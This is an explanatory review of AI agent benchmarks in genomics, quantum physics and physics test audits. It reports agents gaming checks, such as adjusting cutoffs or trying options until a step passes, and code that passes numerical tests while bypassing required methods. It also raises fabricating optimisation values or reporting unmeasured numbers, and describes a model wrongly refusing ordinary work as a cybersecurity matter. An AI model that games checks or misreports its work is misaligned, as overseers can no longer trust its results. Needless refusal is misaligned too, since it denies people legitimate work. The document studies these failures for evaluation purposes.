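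These examples were selected from the models' own summaries, and Li and Ho do not count how often each kind of failure occurred. One of their reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, instead thought most of the agents failed on discrepancies in the data because they weren't cautious enough.

Which account is right affects how a supervisor can catch an agent's errors. If the model records a fault in its notes but carries on anyway, a careful reader of the notes can catch the error. Someone has to look at the data to find a fault that the model never detected.

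### How errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a seven-step analysis correctly only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷) if every step has to be right. At 99% per step, the figure is 93%. Conversely, a pass rate of 28.7% over six decisions would correspond to about 81% per decision, but this is only an illustration because GPT-5.6 Sol's results are so uneven.

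The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice, an agent may notice a strange result and go back, or a scientist may check one stage before asking for the next. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents in a way that resembles this supervised work. It has 97 tasks, built from published biological studies and divided into 662 steps. The agent receives one step at a time and keeps its files and earlier answers. A typical task has seven steps, but many of them branch from a common starting point, and the longest chain of dependent steps is usually only three.

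In one public task, the agent studies an unusual type of kidney cell. It first finds the 15 genes whose activity is most increased in these cells and the 15 whose activity is most decreased, using cutoffs given in the prompt. Later it must identify which proteins switch those genes on or off, and check whether four key genes have become more or less accessible in the packed DNA.

Twelve models were tested, two of them with more than one harness. Average scores, which include partial credit, ranged from 0.43 for Grok 4.3 to 0.57 for Claude Opus 5. Excluding steps that only required choosing from a list, the models reached the success threshold of 0.7 on only 15% to 24% of steps at the first attempt.

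All the models scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second step than on the first, and most stayed below their first-step score after that. They also did worse on steps that relied on their own earlier answers. This is consistent with errors carrying over, but later steps in a study may also be harder. A cleaner test would give some agents the correct earlier answers and compare their scores with those of agents relying on their own.

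In a second version of the test, an agent that scored below 0.7 on a step learned that it had failed and could try again, up to a total of three attempts. Average scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.67, but the models reached 0.7 on only 22% to 34% of steps. Shaked and Nagisetty regard the improvement as an upper limit on the feedback's value, because an agent can keep adjusting a cutoff until its list of genes passes without finding its mistake. They saw agents similarly try one option after another on multiple-choice steps.

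The most common failure was to return far too many or far too few results. Shaked and Nagisetty used Claude Opus 5 to describe failed attempts on 150 of the steps and a clustering program to group similar ones. Leaving aside Grok 4.3, which behaved differently, the groups were as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of grouped failures, by model |
|---|---|
| Submitted more than the step asked for | 37–55% |
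| Replaced the stated criterion with its own | 22–34% |
| Followed a different procedure | 10–16% |
| Relied on prior knowledge instead of the data | 3–15% |
| Submitted less than the step asked for | 4–12% |

Some agents tested only candidate genes they had listed themselves, although the instructions were to test every gene in the dataset. Others returned a fixed number of top genes for every group of cells. Half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures were answers it had written from memory.

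Only 42% of the failed attempts fell into any of these groups, and no human checked the labels, so the percentages are rough. The pattern is still worrying for regulated work. Laboratories write procedures so that different analysts handle the same sample in the same way, but many of these agents had clear instructions and didn't follow them. Their output would often look reasonable to a reader who didn't compare it with the procedure.

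### Reproducing the analyses behind published papers

The tasks in *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) are closer in size to a real research project. Agents received the raw data from 20 published biology studies, an average of 67 gigabytes per study, and had up to 24 hours to produce 138 outputs, such as tables of gene activity. A program compared these outputs with the published versions. The agents could go online for software and general reference data, but a separate model blocked requests that might lead them to the original paper.

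GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, reproducing an average of 48% of each study's outputs closely enough to pass. Kimi K3 scored 47%, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero. Claude Opus 5, the best model in OmicsBench, scored only 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525.

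The marking is strict because many outputs receive several scores, for instance for having the right genes, samples and values, and the program multiplies these together. An output with three equal scores needs about 0.93 on each to reach the pass mark of 0.8. Koch and colleagues chose this mark after experts rated whether 25 outputs kept the meaning of the original. The outputs that the experts considered good enough scored 0.8 on average. Unless they all scored exactly 0.8, some fell below the mark, so the benchmark probably fails some work that a biologist would accept.

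Models did worse on larger studies, with an average score of 37% on those with less than 50 gigabytes of data and 10% on those with more than 100. As the chain of analysis grew longer, the pass rate rose and then fell, from 30% for outputs that came straight from the raw data to 44% for those one stage further on and 24% for those beyond that. If errors simply compounded, it would have fallen steadily. One possible reason for the rise is that a later result, such as a list of the most affected genes, can be correct despite small errors in the table it came from.

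Stopping early and retrying endlessly were about twice as common among the lowest-scoring attempts as overall. These failures are easy to detect, unlike a wrong statistical method in a finished report.

The BixBench3 prompt tells the agent which methods, settings and filters to use. Koch and colleagues had to specify these because an agent that chose a different but valid method would produce different numbers and fail. OmicsBench prompts often specify cutoffs for the same reason. Both benchmarks use real data but leave the agent fewer choices than GeneBench-Pro does, and GeneBench-Pro has to use simulated data to mark those choices fairly. None of the three therefore measures how well a model exercises judgement on real data.

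Results across the benchmarks suggest how much that judgement matters. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 46% on BixBench3, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, but only 4.6% on GeneBench-Pro, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%. The comparison is imprecise because the scoring rules and settings differ, and Koch and colleagues ran each model only once per study. But it fits the idea that many models can now carry out an analysis someone else has planned, while far fewer can plan one. A laboratory with detailed written procedures might find the cheaper GLM 5.2 good enough, provided the model follows them.

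### When an unreliable analysis is still useful

OpenAI argues that models could be valuable well before they are reliable. An attempt at a GeneBench-Pro problem costs a few dollars, while 20 to 40 hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour costs $4,000 to $8,000. Jennifer Grundman, an outside reviewer, expects that models that do well on these problems could help researchers explore data and choose a workflow, even if they can't finish the job alone.

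Whether this saves money depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a specialist needs 30 hours to do an analysis, the model is right 28.7% of the time, and the specialist must check every answer and start again if it is wrong. The model saves time only if a check takes less than 28.7% of 30 hours, or about 8.6 hours. An experienced analyst may manage that when reading well-documented code, but it is much less likely if the only way to find a hidden fault is to explore the raw data from scratch. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error, and a missed error in a diagnosis or a criminal case would be far more serious than a few lost hours of work.

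A cheaper check is to run the model several times and see whether its answers agree. This should help with problems that GPT-5.6 Sol usually solves, because most runs would give the right answer. On problems it never solves, the runs might all agree on the same wrong answer, and pass rates alone don't show how often that happens.

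## Tests of quantum calculations, code and laboratory control

Quantum scientists often have better ways to check a model's work than running the model repeatedly. They can compare a calculation with a known result, test an agent in a simulated laboratory whose settings only the testers know, or apply the settings it chooses to a real device and measure what happens.

### Calculations with a known answer

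*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. In results from October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21.

The problems are much closer to research than the textbook questions that Minami and colleagues used. Specialists supplied the hardest problems they could think of that related to current research and met three conditions: the answer was easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Most often they changed the conditions of a calculation from one of their own recent papers. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. The organisers kept problems that models could already solve, so they did not select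 the set to make models fail. They also advised contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it, so the set leaves out the most original work.

One problem starts from a published calculation about a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime and requires the same quantity in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, rework its equations and solve them numerically. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

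Judging by their themes, 28 of the 50 problems concern quantum physics: seven on quantum field theory, five each on quantum phases of matter, scattering amplitudes, and holography and entanglement, four on electronic structure, and two on particle physics. Another three, on lattice theories, probably do too. No theme covers quantum computing, so the score is only indirect evidence of how well a model can design quantum circuits or run a quantum device.

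GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would generate a given curve. No agent solved it, and the intended solution partly depended on a loose reading of the question. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong, but when the contributors looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answers matched the corrected versions.

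Without web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 problems, and it wrongly declared two of the others impossible. Each agent attempted the set only once with search and once without, so a gap of three problems may be due to chance. Search can also mislead a model. Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of from the question, a mistake it didn't make without search.

### From a calculation to a research project

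The same models do much worse when they have to decide what to calculate. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research projects. Twelve of the tasks are in quantum information or atomic physics. The agent receives a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a new researcher, and then has up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, run the calculations and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers satisfy every automatic check and its paper meets every criterion the task's author marked as essential. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the paper.

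| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, with web search | 98% | 92% |
| FrontierPhysics, numerical checks only | 39.3% | 45.8% |
| FrontierPhysics, full pass | 23.2% | 27.4% |
| FrontierPhysics, full pass in at least one of three attempts | 30.4% | 44.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's score is about 75 points lower on FrontierPhysics. The requirements for the paper explain only about 16 of those points, because the model passed the numerical checks in 39% of attempts. Grading errors also explain little of the gap, since physicists reviewed 168 of the model's attempts at a slightly lower reasoning setting and found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures.

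Most of the gap probably comes from how much of the setup each question provides. A TheoPhysEval problem states the quantity to calculate and gives the input values. But in one FrontierPhysics task, the agent has to find the laser setting at which a long chain of strontium atoms switches from a disordered to an ordered state. It can only take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds at most three atoms, so it must build a model from those measurements and use it to simulate longer chains.

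According to the brief, the experiment works in a regime where an excited atom stops its neighbours from being excited. A specialist would know to use a simplified set of equations or discard measurements that break this rule. GPT-6 Astra missed the hint in all three attempts. Even an agent that takes the hint can go wrong, because the simplest version of those equations isn't accurate enough and the ends of a short chain distort the result.

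You et al. tagged each of 143 failed attempts with one or more reasons for the failure. They found reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough in 48% of the attempts, poor physical intuition in 34%, problems with the literature in 27% and misread or neglected instructions in 26%. Plain mistakes in the physics were less common.

A typical lapse in rigour was a circular check, where the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent might overlook one source of noise when calculating how often a quantum operation fails, then check the figure with a simulation that leaves out the same noise. The two numbers would agree, but both would be too low.

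These pass rates don't show that the models are worse than physicists working under the same limits. Each original project took at least two weeks, and most took far longer, so few specialists could expect to finish one in ten hours.

### Code that runs but gets the physics wrong

Much quantum research consists of writing programs that simulate quantum systems on ordinary computers. *ORBIT-Q* (Zhang and Chen, July 2026) tested agents on 12 research-level programming tasks. One is to optimise a 512-qubit circuit, and another is to work out a device's noise from the results of several circuits. The agent has 30 minutes and must use a specified software package for the quantum part of the calculation.

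As in genomics, a program can run without an error message and still be wrong, here because its instructions describe the wrong physical system. A numerical test catches such a mistake only if it changes the result by more than the test's tolerance. Suppose a program must find the lowest-energy state of a group of atoms, and the test accepts any energy within 0.01 units of the correct value. If the next state is only 0.005 units higher, a program that finds that state instead will pass, even though the state's magnetism and other properties may be completely different.

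An agent can also get the right number without doing the required optimisation. Several tasks require a program to improve a circuit step by step and record the energy after each step. An agent could calculate the final energy directly and make up a smooth series of values leading to it. Such a program would be useless for a larger system, where the direct calculation is impossible. Zhang and Chen forbid this shortcut in their instructions.

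They check each program in three steps, first running it to see whether its output passes the numerical test. GPT-5.5 then reads the source code to see whether it follows the stated physics and uses the required package, and a person reviews the ambiguous cases. In several runs, the output passed the numerical test although the code had bypassed the package, optimised a substitute quantity or left out a required step. Bypassing the package breaks the rules of the test but does not necessarily make the physics wrong. A program with either of the other two faults has not done the stated task.

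With the package TensorCircuit-NG, GPT-5.5 passed 10 of the 12 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven and GLM-5.2 six. Zhang and Chen attributed two of the 16 failures to bypassing the package and two to solving a different problem from the one set. Most of the rest were easier to spot, such as a missing program or one that ran out of time. Two of Claude Opus 4.8's three failures were refusals in which the agent wrongly treated exploring the package's code as a cybersecurity matter.

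GPT-5.5 passed only eight tasks with a rival package, PennyLane, and four with each of two others. Zhang and Chen wrote TensorCircuit-NG, which is a reason for some caution about its first place. The comparison still shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the software it has to use. GPT-5.5's successful TensorCircuit-NG programs took about 2.2 times as long to run as the experts' versions.

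### Reading calibration plots

An agent that runs a quantum processor also has to interpret measurements. Calibration produces many plots, and an experienced physicist can often tell at a glance whether an experiment worked. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 examples from 22 kinds of experiment. Of the examples, 57 came from real hardware and the rest from simulations. The models had to describe the plot, judge the outcome, decide whether a fitted curve was reliable, read off values and work out what to do next.

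The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 72.3 out of 100. Models were much better at describing plots than at interpreting them. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 90.9 on description but 54.7 on judging whether a fit was reliable. These models date from early 2026 and have since been replaced.

In 85% of their wrong diagnoses, the models called a failed experiment a success. Across all the models, they classed 61% of the experiments with poorly chosen settings as behaving as expected. An agent with this bias would save bad settings and base later steps on them.

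Labelled examples of each possible outcome raised the leading models' diagnosis scores, from 71.2 to 89.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 60.5 to 89.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, several open-weight models did worse when given many examples at once, and a version of Qwen3.5 lost 18 points. Cao and colleagues had at most 21 samples of any one kind of experiment, too few to show which kinds a model handles safely.

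### Simulated laboratories and verified autonomy

To run an experiment, an agent has to choose what to measure as well as read plots correctly, and it may report a number it never measured. In *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering* (September 2026), Guo, Li and colleagues define verified autonomy as an agent's ability to complete an engineering task and support its conclusions with evidence gathered during the task. When recorded data can't show whether a calibration or design is good, the testers try it under conditions the agent hasn't seen.

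The simulated laboratory logs every experiment and prevents the agent from accessing the device's true properties or the grading program. The grader can use the logged data to recalculate any measured value the agent reports, and it applies any calibration the agent submits to newly simulated data.

The team tested 17 systems on 39 pass-or-fail tasks, giving each system three attempts per task of up to three hours each. Pass rates ranged from 3% to 78%. Of the 1,510 failures, 937 ended without an answer, often because the agent was still running experiments when time ran out. About 310 others were properly submitted answers with the science wrong, which are harder to notice than missing answers. There were about 480 passes. These totals combine strong and weak systems, so the best systems' submitted answers were right more often than the overall ratio of passes to wrong answers.

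The systems were also inconsistent. Of the 249 combinations of system and task with at least one pass, only 34% passed all three times, so a single pass is poor evidence that the next run will succeed.

Some tasks contain traps like those real laboratories face. In one, the agent must tune a decoder, a program that works out which errors occurred in a group of physical qubits protecting a single unit of quantum information. The laboratory notebook recommends settings based on measurements of separate groups. But the task requires joining groups, which creates linked errors along the seam. The earlier measurements couldn't show these errors. The strongest agents ignored the recommendation, measured the joined groups and passed.

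A simulator can only expose faults that its makers have built into it. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration in a Physics-Grounded Environment*, built a simulator of superconducting chips in which control pulses arrive distorted and the qubits' properties drift, even partway through a scan. It revealed weaknesses in two-qubit operations that a simpler version did not. Guo, Li and colleagues also ran all their tests in simulation, so their pass rates may not hold on hardware.

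### Calibrating a superconducting processor

*Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, June 2026) reports that an agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits on a real superconducting processor in 4.7 hours. The agent chose and ran the measurements without an operator, although someone had to reconnect cables by hand. The team estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip.

The agent used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 that the team had trained further on records of earlier calibrations. It also had a library of written procedures that the team had developed with experts on smaller devices. The result is therefore better evidence of what a specialised system can do than of what an off-the-shelf model can do. Kimi K2.6, which the team tried without this training and in a different harness, made 69 tool calls but didn't reliably carry out the requested experiment.

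The agent saves a result only if the measurement meets a set of criteria. A peak must stand out from the noise by more than three standard deviations. A fitted curve must have an R² above 0.9, meaning it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the data. An oscillation must have at least ten data points per cycle, and the signal must be at least ten times as strong as the noise.

If a result fails, the agent goes back to the step that probably caused the problem. For example, after searching for a qubit's frequency, it applies pulses that should make the qubit swing between 0 and 1. If the swings don't fit the expected transition, the agent returns to the frequency search, because it may have found the wrong peak. If the map of frequency against magnetic field is unclear, the agent remeasures it. If a qubit's frequency has shifted a lot by the final measurements, the agent repeats the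 earlier steps.

Xu and colleagues say their thresholds keep errors in the saved values below 5%. They derive this figure from the Cramér–Rao bound, which gives the best precision any unbiased method can achieve. The figure therefore depends on the fitted curve being the right one and the fitting method being close to ideal.

An expert and the agent each calibrated the same 16 randomly chosen qubits. Their results agreed within measurement uncertainty on 14 qubits. On the other two, they chose different readout strengths, and the agent's choice gave slightly more accurate operations. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8 hours.

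The expert calibrated all 112 qubits on the chip, including the four that the agent's rules had excluded. Across the whole chip, the expert's qubits also held a superposition for longer, with a median of 14.4 microseconds against 7.9 for the agent's. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the 16 shared qubits, but a sample that small can easily miss a real difference.

The team attributes the shorter times to the agent's choice of magnetic field. Each qubit has a setting at which magnetic noise affects it least. The expert tuned every qubit to that setting, while the agent only came close. The agent's measurements may have been accurate and its fits good enough to pass every rule, even though it missed the best settings.

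### Ninety days with a neutral-atom processor

*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that used general-purpose models from the GLM-5 family to help maintain an array of rubidium atoms for 90 days. Lasers hold the atoms in place and control them, but the lasers and their alignment drift, so the calibrations have to be repeated. The agent logged 877 jobs, ranging from single readings to complete maintenance rounds.

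A physicist started each piece of work and approved anything outside the written procedures. Some limits didn't depend on the model. For example, the program that steered the laser mirrors capped each step at 2 volts, whatever the agent requested. After each fit, ordinary software recorded the result as accepted, inconclusive or failed, though a few log entries had no verdict.

The study shows that an agent can do this work for months under supervision. It provides much weaker evidence that the agent does the work well, because Guo, Ye and colleagues made no controlled comparison with normal operation. The figure of 877 is the number of jobs carried out and does not measure how many decisions were correct.

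The deployment showed two ways an agent could misjudge working equipment. When the agent wrote its own analysis script, it sometimes reported a failed experiment because a single curve fit had failed. Its decisions became more consistent once it had to use the laboratory's existing program, which retries the fit from different starting points. On another occasion, two readings taken seven seconds apart showed a laser moving far from its normal frequency. Someone was adjusting the laser by hand, but the change looked like a fault. The agent couldn't determine the cause from the readings, so the right response was to report the change and say that its cause was unknown.

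### What a check on the device can miss

Quantum processors are unusually well suited to testing agents because many measurements take only seconds or minutes and can be repeated. The neutral-atom team, for instance, checked operations on single qubits with randomised benchmarking. The method applies a random series of operations, then one that should return the qubit to its starting state, and measures how often it does. If each operation were 99.9% accurate and there were no other errors, the qubit would return about 91% of the time after 99 operations. The return rate falls faster with the length of the series when the operations are less accurate, so the test can measure their quality without relying on the agent's report.

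Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. If a measurement has a random error of 1% and a constant bias of 2%, averaging 100 repeats cuts the random error to 0.1% and leaves the bias at 2%. Xu and colleagues calibrated eight qubits three times, switching the system off in between, and the results varied by an average of only 1.8%. This is good evidence that the calibration is consistent, but it does not rule out a systematic error that recurs in every run.

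A high R² can't rule out such a mistake. Tripathy and Krishnan point out that a fit can match a peak produced by a defect in the chip instead of the qubit. The match may be very good, but every later measurement will then start from the wrong frequency. A second kind of measurement can expose the error, as long as its analysis doesn't rely on the same assumption. The superconducting qubits near, but not at, their best magnetic field are a harder case, because the measured values can be right and only the choice of setting is poor. The agent has to compare several settings to catch that.

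A calibration that is correct when the agent saves it can also be out of date by the time someone uses it. In Tripathy and Krishnan's simulator, the rest of the chip keeps drifting while the agent works on one qubit. Real chips drift at different rates. On the 112-qubit processor, the median drift in qubit frequency was only 85 kilohertz over three days.

Checks on single qubits also miss errors that appear only when qubits work together, such as those at the boundary between joined groups. Xu and colleagues leave two-qubit operations and interference between neighbouring qubits to future work, so their 108 calibrated qubits are not yet a working 108-qubit computer. Running a calculation with a known answer on many qubits at once would be a stronger test, though a wrong result wouldn't by itself show which setting caused it.

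## Expert checks of the tests themselves

A written test can have errors in its questions, its answer key or its grader, the program or model that compares each answer with the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check all three for six physics benchmarks. Most of the failures the physicists examined were caused by errors in the tests rather than by the models.

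### The physics audit

The team, led from Yale University, matched problems to physicists who worked in the relevant subfield. The physicists decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault for each failure. The benchmark was at fault if the question was ambiguous or incomplete or the reference answer was wrong. The grader was at fault if the question and reference answer were sound and it had rejected a correct answer. The model was at fault only if it had answered a sound question incorrectly.

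Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exams. The auditors reviewed 152 questions from these sets that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, and judged that the model was wrong on only four.

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives:

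P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

PHYBench's grader gave the model zero because it did not detect that the model's answer was equal to the reference answer. The grader measures how much two expressions differ in form.

Errors like this can change which model looks best. On the original PHYBench scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 26.5%. After correction, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly ahead. A buyer using the original scores might have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol largely because of how it writes formulas.

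Faulty questions and answer keys were the main problem in HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam. In one question, the model had to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The reference solution had an error in the final arithmetic, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

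A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient and lost the mark, because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds.

The table gives the auditors' findings and GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores. Grader errors are unknown for the last two benchmarks because the auditors had no original marks for individual questions.

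| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
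| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Subjects other than physics are also affected. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong.

### How hard tests collect errors

*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave in materials. GPT-5 solved 30% of them, the average for 17 models was 11.4%, and 18 problems were not solved by any model. Pan and colleagues concluded that current models could not work as research assistants. Auditors later found faults in 30 of the 50 problems, repaired 29 and dropped one.

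The way the problems were written may explain why so many had faults. The physicists used a shared spreadsheet that ran four models on each draft, and they revised their problems to make them harder. A second physicist checked each problem once all four models had failed it. This process favours hard problems, but also problems with wrong answer keys, because a model that solves one of those correctly is marked wrong.

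Suppose 10 of 100 draft problems have a wrong answer key and the models can solve 80% of the other 90. Keeping only the problems that defeat the models leaves 18 sound ones and the 10 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 10% to 36%. If the models can solve 95% of the sound problems, the faulty share rises to 69%. The second physicist's check therefore has to catch more errors as models improve. Errors can also occur without this kind of selection, as contributors to TheoPhysEval found when they discovered mistakes in their own solutions.

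A faulty question can also mislead researchers about what models don't understand. In one CMT-Benchmark problem, the solver must decide which of four statements are true of a set of tiny magnets in two magnetic fields, one along a chosen axis and one across it. According to one statement, the magnets go through a symmetry-breaking transition at some strength of the cross field. This is true only if the field along the axis is zero, but the question didn't specify whether it was. The reference answer treated the statement as false, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as true. Pan and colleagues had cited what appears to be the same problem as evidence that models misunderstand symmetry. The auditor added the condition that the field along the axis is zero, which made the statement true.

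CritPt went through a more elaborate review. More than 50 physicists based its problems on their own research (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*). Each problem took over 40 hours of expert work on average, and most went through at least three rounds of revision. The best model at the time, GPT-5, scored 5.7%, or 12.6% with code and web search.

Zhu and colleagues keep the answers to the 70 test problems private so that models cannot train on them. Their grading server accepts only complete sets of answers and returns only an overall score. This makes cheating harder, but outsiders can't see which answers the server marked wrong or check whether it graded them correctly.

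The auditors therefore had to work out their own reference answers, which they had the expertise to do for 56 of the 70 problems. In one problem, the solver must find the energy of a quantum system without being told which of two common conventions to use, and the conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. The auditors repaired 19 faulty problems and dropped two. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the remaining 54, while the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% on all 70.

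GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems before any repairs, so the repairs explain little of this gap. The 14 missing problems can't explain it either, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed them all. Most of the gap must come from differences in the answer keys, the graders or how the model was run. For example, Ansari and colleagues gave the model tools, which would matter if Artificial Analysis did not.

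Another possibility is that some of the auditors' answers are wrong in the model's favour. The auditors were allowed to use AI tools if they verified the results themselves, and an auditor who relied too heavily on a model's derivation could have copied its mistake into the new answer key. Anthropic's audit is some evidence against this being the main cause. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after experts corrected 31 CritPt problem statements, although Anthropic has an interest in high scores.

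### Wrong answers marked as right

For the first four benchmarks in the table, the auditors reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, but none of the 252 it had apparently answered correctly. This kind of review can only raise a score. Suppose a grader accepts 60 of 100 answers, and specialists find that 30 of the 40 rejected answers were right. The corrected score would be 90%. If 8 of the 60 accepted answers were wrong, the true score would be 82%, but the specialists would miss those errors because they checked only the rejected answers.

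A wrong answer can pass because the answer key contains the same mistake, perhaps one the model learned from a textbook. A model can also guess the right option or reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a lenient grader can overlook a missing condition. Ansari and colleagues calculated their final scores from new runs with a different grader, but for those 252 questions the grader still relied on reference answers that no auditor had checked.

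Removing questions also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because the 86 HLE-Physics questions the auditors dropped were all ones it had apparently failed. Of the 116 that remained, the model had already answered 104, or 90%, correctly at least once. It would have scored well on these even if the dropped questions had been sound. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly and only the answer key was wrong.

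CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison. The auditors reviewed all 50 problems regardless of how the model had answered, kept 49, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. The rise in the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2% is therefore good evidence that the original materials understated its ability. This conclusion assumes that the repairs were fair, and only one physicist reviewed each problem.

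Specialists also disagree about what caused a failure. Two reviewers classified 196 of the 250 failures in the other four sets and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. Most of these disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the grader was the cause. In 22 cases, one reviewer attributed the failure to the model and the other didn't. The final count was 12 model errors, so even if all 22 disputed cases were also model errors, at least 216 of the 250 failures would have had another cause. However, the reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review, which could have led both of them to the same wrong classification.

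### Marking answers to unsettled questions

Some expert questions have no single correct answer, so specialists have to mark the responses. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2026) did this for high-temperature superconductivity in *Expert evaluation of LLM world models*. Certain copper compounds carry electricity without resistance at temperatures as high as about −140°C, and physicists still disagree about why.

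Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions. Some have numerical answers, such as the chemical composition at which a material's electronic structure changes, while others require the evidence behind a disputed theory. Six AI systems answered them in December 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Perplexity could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built, drew on 1,726 selected papers, most of them cited in review articles the specialists had recommended.

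The specialists marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good on each of four criteria: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. For the two systems that regularly returned images, they also marked how relevant the images were.

NotebookLM scored highest for balance, completeness and evidence. The systems that searched the web often cited popular articles or unreviewed preprints, and they sometimes presented speculation as accepted fact. A library of selected papers excludes many of these sources. But the team had also told NotebookLM to summarise the main competing views, favour experimental results and write for a reader with a physics PhD. These instructions closely match the marking criteria, so they probably explain some of its lead. Selected sources also did not guarantee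 the top score on every criterion. Gemini was among the top three for balance and completeness (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*).

The two systems given selected papers still missed relevant papers that didn't use the same terms as the question. For one question about a disputed theory, the specialists expected ten kinds of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. Systems also cited early evidence on how electrons pair up in some of these materials but left out later papers in the same library that had revised the conclusion. The team's own system chose figures mainly by their captions and couldn't take measurements from the figures. A regulator that limits a model to approved documents could run into similar problems, such as answers based on guidance the regulator has since replaced.

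All six systems are now two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of marking is hard to repeat for each new model because it takes so much time from a few specialists.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

PHYBench was meant to measure physics reasoning, but its original scores also depended on whether a model wrote its formulas in the expected form. This is a failure of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test traits they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

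For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly all had at least one weakness. Only 53% gave evidence of their validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that had two reviewers each, so these figures are approximate.

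A test can be invalid even if its answer key is flawless. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones. Many benchmarks also require a particular output format, so a model can lose marks for something unrelated to the subject. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately.

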